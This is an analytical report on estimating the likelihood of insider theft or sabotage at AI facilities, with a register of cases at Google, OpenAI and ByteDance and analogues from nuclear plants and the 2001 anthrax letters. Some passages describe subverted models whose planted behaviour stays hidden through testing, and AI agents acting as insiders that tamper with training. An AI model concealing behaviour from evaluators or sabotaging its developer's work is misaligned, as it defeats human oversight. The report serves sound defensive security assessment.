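# Assessing the risk of insider attacks on AI facilities without a precedent

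## Defining the attack to be assessed

An insider attack on an AI facility is deliberate theft or sabotage by someone the operator has trusted with access. In the worst cases, a hostile state obtains a dangerous AI model, or a saboteur plants hidden behaviour in a model that millions of people use. As of December 2026, no catastrophic insider attack on an AI facility is publicly known. Companies and governments still have to decide how much to spend on guarding against one, and that decision depends on an estimate of its probability, even if the estimate is unstated.

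Smaller cases exist. On 29 January 2026, Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted at trial in San Francisco of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. *When Trusted Access Becomes a Threat*, by the law firm BakerHostetler, reports that Ding took hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology and used them to build a startup in China. Anyone who says that an insider attack has never happened therefore has to specify what kind of attack they mean.

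### Who counts as an insider

*Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2020 guide for the nuclear industry from the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines an insider as someone with authorised access to a facility, its activities or its sensitive information who could commit a malicious act or help someone else commit one. An insider has up to three advantages over an outsider: access, authority over other people, and knowledge of how the place works. One of these can be enough. For example, a headquarters manager who rarely visits the plant could use their authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order. The guide also counts as insiders people who are not on the payroll, such as vendors, contractors, first responders and government inspectors, and it treats remote access to a computer network as access.

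In this report, an insider is a person with authorised access to a site, system or secret. At an AI company, insiders include research engineers, night guards, contract cleaners and chip suppliers' technicians who replace faulty boards.

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes anyone who "has or had" access. This makes sense for secrets, since people who resign still remember what they learned. A former employee counts here when they misuse something they took or learned while they were authorised. CISA also includes negligence and accidents, but these are not deliberate attacks, so an employee who unknowingly helps an outsider by clicking on a malicious link does not count here. A blackmailed employee does count, because that person knows what they are doing. AI agents with access to company systems raise a similar danger,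 and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat them as insiders too, but "AI insiders" are a separate class with a separate record.

The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives, which can act alone or together. The grievances can be ordinary, and CISA mentions people who want to "get even" over a missed promotion, a bonus or a dismissal. Other insiders act because an outsider has approached them. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security, Martin and Mercer (2025) regard insiders recruited and directed by a capable foreign state as the most dangerous. They also report that most known insiders turned after they joined, and that infiltrators who arrive with a hostile plan are less common. If that pattern holds at AI companies, a background check at hiring examines most future insiders before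 there is anything to find.

Senior staff can also pose a threat. In *AI Integrity*, a study of tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about junior researchers, who work directly on training and whose actions attract less attention in the organisation.

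### What an AI facility holds

An AI facility is a data centre, office or laboratory where a company designs, trains, stores or runs frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the cost of training and needs only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it.

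The weights exist in more than one place. Engineers save checkpoints during a long training run so they can restart after a failure, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. The same buildings hold training data, proprietary algorithms and expensive hardware that stops working without power and cooling. The offices matter too, because much of an AI company's knowledge is in documents, chat messages and people's heads.

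### Four target events

A target event is the precisely defined attack whose probability someone wants to estimate. An AI facility faces at least four.

The first is theft of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights carry risks similar to those of models that developers publish openly, potentially with none of the mitigations, and a thief has no reputation or legal standing to protect. Frontier weights are terabytes in size, which gives the defender some chance of noticing the copying.

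*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic secrets as the novel techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences and could leak in conversation at a party. A thief with the computing power, data and engineers to apply a stolen technique can use it to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them one model that they can use straight away.

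Corrupting or disrupting training damages the model without stealing it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Performance tests catch sabotage fairly easily, but subversion can stay dormant through testing and appear only in use. There is one public allegation of sabotage. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training. It traces the story to a Chinese news source and warns that information is limited.

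The last event is physical destruction. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to an AI data centre could damage network equipment or permanently destroy servers. It adds that saboteurs could halt a site through the water and energy systems that supply it. No US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to such sites.

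The four attacks need separate estimates because they differ in almost everything an estimate depends on. Far more people need to know how a model works than need to read its full weights, so more people could steal the secrets than the weights. Burnt-out servers are hard to miss, but nobody may ever notice a conversation in which an engineer gives away a training method. The public evidence also differs, since the Ding case is a proven theft of closely related secrets, whereas the training case is an allegation.

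A single figure for all four events would hide a large change in one of the less likely ones, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the yearly probability of a serious theft of secrets is 10 percent, each of the other three events has a probability of 0.1 percent, and the four are independent. The probability of at least one is then about 10.3 percent. If the probability of physical destruction rises tenfold, to 1 percent, the combined figure rises only to 11.1 percent. A manager who watches only that figure would hardly react, though the change ought to alter how the company guards its buildings.

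### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security specialists split a risk into parts. Threat concerns who has the will and the means to attack, and how likely they are to try. Vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds against the defences in place. Consequence is the harm that follows. (Multiplying the three gives a popular formula, which has problems of its own.)

Different security measures reduce the threat, the vulnerability or the consequences of an attack. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, which would reduce the threat, ranked first for importance. Hardware that shields weights while a model is running, which reduces vulnerability, ranked fourth for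 importance. Playbooks for responding to an incident, which limit the consequences, ranked third for cost-effectiveness.

Much of the literature on AI security deals only with vulnerability. RAND sorts attackers into five levels of capability and describes the protection that would probably stop each. Insiders share the third level with criminal groups that might put ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million into an operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scheme to secrets and state that it is conditional, describing what an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a particular secret against a particular adversary. Nuclear regulators similarly use a "design basis threat", a description of the attacker whom a site's security must be able to defeat. These tools are useful to engineers, but meeting RAND's third level does not tell a company how many of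 its employees will attempt an attack next year, which is the hardest part of the estimate.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

"Probability" has two meanings that are easy to confuse here. It can mean an observed frequency, which is the number of events in a given period, or a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects an event given everything they know. The two are close for familiar events. When an event has no known cases, its observed frequency is zero, yet few people would bet their company on it being impossible. The estimate therefore has to be a degree of belief, and the practical problem is to keep it from merely reflecting the assessor's mood.

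Suppose a garage has followed 1,000 cars of one model for a year each, and 100 of them broke down. The exposure, meaning the amount of opportunity for the event to happen, is 1,000 car-years. The base rate is 100 breakdowns in 1,000 car-years, or 10 percent a year. The reference class is the group of cars used to calculate that rate. Someone who buys a car of this model and knows nothing else about it can reasonably start with a 10 percent probability that it will break down within a year. This is the prior, the probability held before seeing new evidence.

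Then the car starts to rattle. In the garage's records, 60 of the 100 cars that broke down had rattled beforehand, and 180 of the 900 that did not break down had also rattled. Since 60 of the 240 rattling cars broke down, the buyer should now put the probability of a breakdown at 25 percent. This probability after the evidence is called the posterior. The absence of a rattle is also evidence. Of the 760 cars that never rattled, 40 broke down, so a buyer with a quiet car can lower the estimate to about 5 percent.

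For AI facilities, the natural unit of exposure is the facility-year, one facility operating for one year. Twenty data centres over five years make 100 facility-years. The arithmetic is the same as for the car, but the inputs are difficult to obtain because there is no large set of comparable AI facilities, and people can disagree about which other places are comparable. The unit fits the risk of destruction, which plausibly grows with the number of sites, better than the risk to a secret, which grows with the number of people who know it.

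### A statement that can be checked

None of this works until the target event has a fixed meaning. For theft of weights, a usable statement could read:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, a person with authorised access to a site, system or secret at a listed facility knowingly copies the complete weights of a covered model out of its developer's control, or knowingly helps someone else to do so. The listed facilities are all sites in the United States that hold a full copy of a covered model on 1 January 2027. A covered model is one whose weights the developer has neither published nor lent to outsiders, and which the developer rates under its safety policy as dangerous enough to need protection against theft.

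The statement specifies an actor, an act, a severity threshold, a set of facilities and a period, and each of them settles cases that people would otherwise dispute. For example, the American Security Project recounts that Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026. Without a specified actor, a forecast about "the destruction of AI data centres" might have to count those strikes, which provide no evidence about employees.

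The severity threshold is the hardest part of the definition to write. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, becomes a "critical safety incident" when it results in death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That threshold suits a law about harm, but it makes a poor target event. If an insider stole a model in 2027 and the first victim died in 2029, the record for 2027 would show no incident until 2029. The statement above therefore counts the theft itself and leaves the later harm to the analysis of consequences. It also has to exclude lesser leaks. RAND noted in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. The statement's weakness is that it relies on the developer's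 own rating, so a company could escape the definition by rating its models as harmless. An outside body's rating would be better if one existed.

The other three events need their own thresholds. For theft of secrets, the threshold might be evidence that an outside organisation has used a specific stolen technique. For sabotage of training, it might be the release of a model with deliberately hidden behaviour or the loss of a set number of weeks of work. For destruction, it might be based on the share of a site's computing capacity still out of action after a month.

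The definition also has to specify how an attack would be confirmed. The American Security Project notes that operators rarely report physical intrusions at data centres, because nothing obliges them to. A theft in 2027 might not become public until 2030, if ever. It therefore helps to estimate the probability that an attack occurs separately from the probability that a court, a government or the developer confirms it by a fixed date, such as the end of 2029, because only the second estimate can be scored.

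Discussions of insider risk often include claims like "A malicious insider could seriously compromise a leading AI lab in the coming years." If one expert gives this a 5 percent chance and another gives it 50, they may not disagree, since the first may be thinking of stolen weights and the second of something like the Ding case. No outcome could prove either of them wrong, because "could" stays true whatever happens and "the coming years" has no end date. A 2027 without incidents couldn't change the estimate either, because nobody has specified how many facilities were exposed or what would have counted as a compromise.

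## Checking how empty the record is

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public case of an insider stealing a frontier model's weights or wrecking an AI data centre. Smaller cases resemble the other two target events: a proven theft of secrets at Google, a criminal charge over a hidden recorder at OpenAI, and alleged sabotage at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

| Target event | Known insider cases | Status in December 2026 |
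|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | None confirmed | – |
| Theft of secrets | Google engineer, 2022–23 | Convicted of theft, appealing |
| Theft of secrets | OpenAI engineer, 2026 | Charged with secret recording, trial due in January 2027 |
| Corrupting or disrupting training | ByteDance intern, 2024 | Employer's allegation, no known judgment |
| Physical destruction | None known | – |

This register covers cases in which someone with authorised access deliberately acted against an AI company. It excludes attacks by strangers, such as the alleged attempt to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters reported in NTD's *Man Charged After Molotov Cocktail Attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026). The register is probably incomplete, because many lawsuits by employers against departing staff over confidential files get little attention.

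The last column separates what a court has found from what a prosecutor or an employer alleges. Counting every accusation would overstate the number of cases, while counting only convictions would miss some. One compromise is to weight each allegation by how likely it is to be true, so an accusation that seems 60 percent likely counts as 0.6 of a case.

### Theft of weights

Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025 (*International AI Safety Report*, 2026). That still appears to hold a year later. The most prominent new insider case of 2026, at OpenAI, concerns recorded conversations, and the company said in October that it had no sign that weights were stolen.

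The word "confirmed" excludes a theft that a company suspects but cannot prove. The word "theft" also excludes the one or two leaks of highly capable models that RAND had counted by 2024. Those leaks are still relevant to how well companies keep control of their models, so an assessor should list them separately.

The clean record also covers a short time. The target event involves models that their developers consider dangerous enough to need protection, and few of those existed before 2025. That year, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The record for such models therefore spans about two years at a handful of companies. Even if insiders stole one every ten years on average, the most likely result over two years would be no thefts.

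### The Google engineer

The Google case has the strongest evidence. Linwei Ding worked there as a software engineer from 2019. According to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, he was setting up his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive, while still employed by Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

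The stolen pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. This information helps a company train large models, but the pages did not include any model's weights. The threshold suggested in the previous section for theft of secrets was evidence that an outside organisation has used a specific stolen technique. Ding's case seems to fall short, since the prosecutors describe plans and investor pitches but no working copy.

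In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August and upheld the others. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that the theft would do so. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

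Ding's sentence was light. He received a prison term of one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. The US State Department has also sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, but a sanction is an executive decision and proves nothing about the espionage counts.

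The register should therefore list a proven theft with a commercial motive and leave the role of the Chinese state open. The jury heard that Ding had applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and had written about helping China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The jury and the judge drew different conclusions from the evidence. A criminal court must acquit if it has reasonable doubt, but someone estimating a risk can still include the state's possible role by assigning it a probability.

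### The ByteDance intern

TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports ByteDance's allegation that a doctoral intern surnamed Tian tampered with an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed Tian that August and later sued in Beijing's Haidian district for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

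According to rumours, the tampering involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated" (Mo and Goh, 2024) and says that the intern disrupted a research project in its commercialisation technology team but affected no official projects or other business. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in public and to play it up in court, so neither its reassurances nor the sum it demanded is a reliable measure of the damage.

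The intern did not immediately respond to questions from Mo and Goh, so the published story comes almost entirely from one side. No judgment appears to be public as of December 2026. ByteDance's statement and lawsuit make the story more credible than a rumour, but they come from an interested party.

If the allegation is true, this was sabotage. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the intern planted hidden behaviour in a model that customers later used, so the record for subversion is empty. It is unclear whether the case would meet a threshold based on lost weeks of work. The tampering reportedly lasted up to two months, but the company has not said how much work its researchers had to repeat.

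Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, reports that the intern also co-wrote a paper that won an award from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading AI conference. ByteDance's commercial products and technology department had published the paper with Peking University. If the company's account is correct, a manager who watched only for weak performance would have had little reason to worry about the intern. The case fits Banerjee and Aarne's concern about junior researchers well.

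### The OpenAI engineer

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in an executive meeting room at the company's San Francisco offices. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on 9 October. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) describes him as a 35-year-old Saudi national who joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors have charged him with one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

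According to the complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, but office cameras had recorded him near it about six times in September. OpenAI put a camera in the room after the recorder was found, and the FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan entering and checking the place where the recorder had been. He still counts as an insider for this register because the company had given him access to the building.

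OpenAI fired Alfozan. It said in October that it had "no indications" at that time that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is useful evidence about weights, but it does not cover spoken information, which a recorder in a meeting room would capture. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports an accusation that the recorder worked for several days. The public accounts do not settle whether anyone outside the company heard a recording, and the complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with one.

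The Saudi state soon came under suspicion. On 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had pointed to his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. They also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover a bail bond of any amount, an offer Tse called "problematic".

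The spying theory has weakened since then. On 17 November Chhabria, the judge in the Ding case, set Alfozan's trial for 20 January 2027 and said he was concerned that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. A week later Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. According to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

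The defence wrote that prosecutors had conceded finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming that the investigation had ended. Both positions appear in 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on CNBC.

An assessor should grade the parts of this case separately. Someone almost certainly hid a recorder at OpenAI, because the company found it. Camera footage supports the claim that Alfozan planted it, but that claim has not yet been tested at trial. The claim that he did it for a foreign state is weaker still, and prosecutors have not charged him with that. Given the partial acquittal in the Ding case as well, the register contains no court finding that currently stands that a state directed an insider at an AI company. Martin and Mercer regard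 state-directed insiders as the most dangerous kind, so headlines about "AI spies" make the evidence on the worst threat look stronger than it is.

### AI agents

AI agents with access to company systems need a separate register from employees. If an agent tampered with a training run, a combined register would include a case of sabotage even though no employee had done anything wrong. Combining them would also make incident rates misleading, because opportunities for an attack have to be counted differently for agents and employees. A company may run thousands of agents at once, some for only a few hours, while an engineer may stay for years. Agent incidents might rise in a given year only because companies ran many more agents, and the rise would say little about whether employees had become less trustworthy.

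### Why public silence is weak evidence

An empty row in the register can mean that nobody attacked, that nobody noticed the attack, or that the people who noticed kept quiet. Visibility is the probability that an attack, if it happened, would be detected and become publicly known. When visibility is low, an empty record should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Some of the target events are much easier to notice than others. Hundreds of people would know within hours if a server hall burnt down, so the empty row for physical destruction is fairly good evidence that no insider has destroyed a major AI site. The empty row for stolen weights is weaker evidence, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The absence of known subversion cases provides almost no reassurance.

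The Google case shows how long even a clumsy theft can last. Ding copied files over about eleven months and stayed at the company for another eight. Chhabria's description of the theft as "feeble" may have helped Ding in court, but it makes a clean record less reassuring. A better-organised thief would probably have been harder to catch, and the thieves companies catch are likely to be less careful than the ones they miss.

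Even when companies notice an incident, they usually deal with it privately. The best-known figures come from the *2014 US State of Cybercrime Survey*, which CSO magazine ran with the US Secret Service, Carnegie Mellon University and the accounting firm PwC. More than 500 respondents from American businesses and public bodies reported handling about three-quarters of insider incidents internally, without taking legal action or involving the police.

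All three cases in the register led to legal action, so the survey's ratio would suggest about nine more that stayed private. That estimate is very rough, because the survey is twelve years old, covers many kinds of organisations and leaves out incidents that respondents didn't notice. Most of the incidents it counts were probably minor offences that an employer could reasonably settle with a warning or a dismissal. The survey suggests only that AI companies have probably had several insider incidents that outsiders have never heard of, and it gives no reason to think that any was catastrophic.

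The ByteDance case nearly stayed private too. The company dismissed the intern in August 2024 but commented publicly only in October, after exaggerated rumours had begun to circulate. Without those rumours, the row for training might be empty. In the OpenAI case, the criminal complaint did not name the company, which chose to identify itself in a separate statement. If it had said nothing, as another company might have, the public would have known only that somebody had hidden a recorder in an unnamed firm's office.

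Companies have understandable reasons not to disclose insider attacks. Publicity can frighten customers, expose security weaknesses and show rivals which secrets are worth stealing. The evidence may also be too thin to accuse a named person. The law does little to make companies disclose, since California's SB 53 counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt as a result.

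A catastrophic attack would probably be much harder to hide than an ordinary one, because dozens of employees would have to work on the response, the company would probably call in the government, and some of the people involved might talk to journalists. This argument is strong for destruction, but for theft it depends on someone noticing, and a state that had obtained a dangerous model would have good reason to use it quietly. The victim's government might also keep quiet, for example to avoid revealing how it had learned of the theft. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence that no catastrophic theft has happened than that no small one has, but nobody has data showing how much better.

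The record is also incomplete because incidents take time to become public. The first public charge against Ding came in March 2024, about 22 months after the copying began. The ByteDance story took three or four months to come out, and the OpenAI recorder became public about two weeks after it was discovered. If another engineer started copying files in early 2026 and the case followed Ding's timetable, the public would hear of it around the end of 2027. An assessor in December 2026 should therefore treat the last two years as only partly observed, even though the most valuable models existed in those years.

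The register also depends on which records people can see. Both American cases come from the federal court in San Francisco, whose documents are open to reporters. China also has leading AI developers, but its only entry became known through rumours, a leaked memo and a civil suit. The apparent difference between the countries may reflect how incidents become public more than how employees behave. A single worldwide rate would hide this problem.

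Better sharing of incidents would fill some of the gaps in the record. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it second in importance among all AI security priorities. They propose trusted channels through which AI companies, other industries and governments could exchange incident reports and security lessons. Until such channels exist, an assessor inside an AI company has an advantage, because the company's personnel files and security logs may contain dismissals, suspicious downloads and failed attempts that never reached the press. Through a shared channel, a company that dismissed an engineer for copying files could report the case without giving any names, and assessors elsewhere could count it.

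## Evidence from nuclear plants and biological laboratories

The record of attacks on AI companies is too short to estimate a rate of attack, so an assessor has to use cases from other fields. Nuclear plants and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are the closest match, because they screen their staff, guard their buildings and face a small chance of very serious harm. Most of the discussion concerns three suspected or proven cases of sabotage at nuclear plants and one series of poisoned letters, and a culprit has confessed in only one of the four.

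### Koeberg, 1982

In December 1982, four bombs exploded at Koeberg, a nuclear power station nearing completion north of Cape Town. Rodney Wilkinson had planted them for the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting South Africa's white minority government. According to *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015), Wilkinson was a draftsman for one of the plant's contractors. After about 18 months there, he stole a set of building plans and took them to the ANC in Zimbabwe. The ANC suspected a trap, so it vetted him before asking him to go back and carry out the attack himself.

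Wilkinson's employer never vetted him. A background check would have revealed his desertion from the army and his opposition to nuclear power. Mail & Guardian's *Hiccups in the holy of holies* (1995) recounts that guards once caught him with smuggled vodka in the main control room, and that a security officer who knew him from the local squash club let him go with a warning. The plant tightened security during 1982 after intruders twice entered its secure zone, but this did little to stop Wilkinson, who was one of about 5,000 people with a reason to be on the site.

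The attack delayed the plant by 18 months and cost about 500 million rand. It released no radiation, because the reactors had not started up and the fuel was out of the bombs' reach. The ANC claimed responsibility the next day, but the authorities did not work out who had carried out the attack. According to the Mail & Guardian, which revealed Wilkinson's identity in 1995, they suspected a team of highly trained saboteurs. The government responded by stepping up raids on neighbouring countries that it accused of sheltering its opponents.

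Much of the detail comes from Wilkinson, who warned that he may remember "the Koeberg story as told rather than the reality" (Carrim, *MK Special Operations Unit Project Interviews*). The ANC and South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission also documented the attack, so the main facts do not depend on his memory alone.

### San Onofre, 2012

The evidence from San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, is much weaker. In late October 2012, staff found a contaminant in the oil system of an emergency diesel generator meant to help cool a reactor if outside power failed. HuffPost's *San Onofre Nuclear Plant Investigating Possible Sabotage Of Safety System* reports that the generator would probably have malfunctioned when needed. Both reactors had been out of service since early that year, so there was no immediate danger. About a month later, the operator, Southern California Edison, reported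 possible sabotage to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and said it had tightened security.

Workers had an obvious possible motive. In August the company had announced that it would lay off more than 700 employees, and it was in a bitter dispute with the union over contracts. Over the previous four years, workers there had raised more safety concerns than workers at any other American plant. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who had worked for the regulator, told HuffPost that disgruntled workers had committed minor sabotage at several other plants, but added that this history did not prove anyone had done so at San Onofre.

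*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security specialists Bunn and Sagan, calls the San Onofre incident "apparent insider sabotage". But a company spokeswoman said, "The evidence is not conclusive that it's tampering," in the Associated Press' *Possible generator tampering found at nuke plant* (2012). No culprit or final finding appears to be public. If an assessor weights allegations by how likely they are to be true, San Onofre should count for well under one case.

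### Doel 4, 2014

On 5 August 2014, someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine at Doel 4, a Belgian reactor near Antwerp. The turbine seized and the reactor shut down automatically. Within a week, Belgian regulators thought a worker had probably done it on purpose, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014).

Investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, but they never identified the person. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that key places had no cameras and that the badge system was inadequate. Investigators also found other suspicious acts at the plant, including jammed locks. They considered terrorism, but the inquiry closed after seven years without establishing a motive or charging anyone. Prosecutors still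 had to decide whether to take certain people to court, and no later outcome appears to be public.

Estimates of the damage differ because they measure different things. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* gives €30 million for repairs alone, while the Belgian broadcaster BRF puts repairs and lost production together at almost €140 million. The reactor restarted on 19 December. The operator, Electrabel, says in *Doel 4* that it added cameras and locks, closed some areas to staff, tightened access controls and stopped letting people enter the most sensitive areas alone. The regulator, FANC, imposed stricter measures on all Belgian nuclear plants. A decade later it published guidance for operators on the "aftercare" of staff, which lists changes in behaviour that could be warning signs (FANC, 2024).

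A separate case at the same site is a warning about background checks. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018), Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor's technician who inspected welds at Doel, passed a security review in 2009. In late 2012 he left to fight for terrorists in Syria. He had been gone for almost two years when the turbine failed, so he was not the saboteur, but he had worked in the plant's most secure areas until shortly before he left.

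Doel 4 shows that an operator can detect an attack without being able to identify the attacker. The operator there knew about the damage within the hour, but the person responsible may have come to work the next day. An AI company that discovered a corrupted training run could likewise confirm an attack but have several hundred engineers who might have done it.

### The anthrax letters, 2001

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, letters containing anthrax spores began to reach American news organisations. Others later reached the offices of two senators. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and seven buildings on Capitol Hill. The letters contained Islamist slogans, and officials first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq.

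The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which few laboratories held, so investigators turned to government scientists. Their first suspect was Steven Hatfill, whom the government eventually exonerated. They then focused on Bruce Ivins, who developed anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland and had helped investigate the letters. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, naming him as the sole attacker. Suggested motives include reviving interest in the anthrax threat, attracting money for his field and improving his standing.

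The FBI's scientific case depended on a flask of spores that Ivins kept. The spores in the letters included several rare genetic variants. The FBI had about a thousand Ames samples from various laboratories tested for four of these variants, and only eight samples contained all four. It traced all eight to the flask. Since other people also had access to the flask, the FBI relied on conventional detective work to single out Ivins.

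In 2011, a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific link to the flask was weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but the same variants might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FBI had not established how much statistical confidence to place in its genetic test results. The FBI said it had never relied on the science alone, but no court ever tested the scientific and other evidence together.

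This dispute affects the case against Ivins more than it affects an estimate of insider risk. If one of his colleagues took spores from the flask, or a scientist elsewhere used another stock, the attacker was still an insider. The letters would stop counting as an insider attack only if an outsider had obtained the strain, for example by stealing it. An assessor can therefore count them as close to one full insider case while being much less sure who sent them.

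The doubt about Ivins's guilt weakens the popular lesson that warning signs precede insider attacks. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Al-Qaeda and the Bomb* (2014), the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern lists signs that his employer missed. He had a history of serious mental illness and of stalking, nobody followed up discrepancies in his clearance forms, and he worked alone at night in the high-containment laboratory just before the mailings. These were good reasons to keep him away from anthrax whether or not he sent the letters. But they support the lesson only if he was the attacker, and some of them are also part of the case against him.

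A presidential order in 2010 led to regulations requiring laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, including anthrax, to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards.

### "Not in my organisation"

Bunn and Sagan draw on cases like these to explain why well-run organisations underestimate the risk from their own staff. Casinos and diamond mines assume that some employees will steal, whereas intelligence agencies and nuclear operators regard their staff as a carefully screened elite. They have good reason to keep saying so, because praising people's loyalty is good for morale. Managers who hear this often enough may conclude that only other organisations have a problem with insiders. Leading AI companies also hire selectively and tell their employees that the work is important, so they could easily make the same mistake.

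The best evidence for the argument comes from thefts of nuclear material. Bunn and Sagan write that insiders committed or helped with every theft whose circumstances are known. The remaining cases also look like insider thefts, because nobody noticed that the material was gone. At a panel transcribed by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Bunn said there had been about twenty confirmed seizures of stolen weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. One of the thieves, Leonid Smirnov, was a trusted, longtime employee of a plant near Moscow. In 1992, he was short of money as the rouble collapsed, and he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months.

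Sharif Mobley's case shows that colleagues can ignore even blunt warnings. Mobley did maintenance work at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told members of his union to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He is not known to have damaged any of the plants.

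In *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, Sagan says that some Japanese officials and nuclear managers considered domestic terrorism "unthinkable" because they believed their compatriots were loyal by nature. At the time, Japan did not require background checks for workers in sensitive positions at its reactors.

### Cases chosen because security failed

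The guide is weak evidence about the probability of an insider attack because Bunn and Sagan looked for disasters. Their collection leaves out plants where thousands of people worked for forty years without attacking anything. It therefore can't show how often the same warning signs appear at plants where no attack happens, or how likely an attack is.

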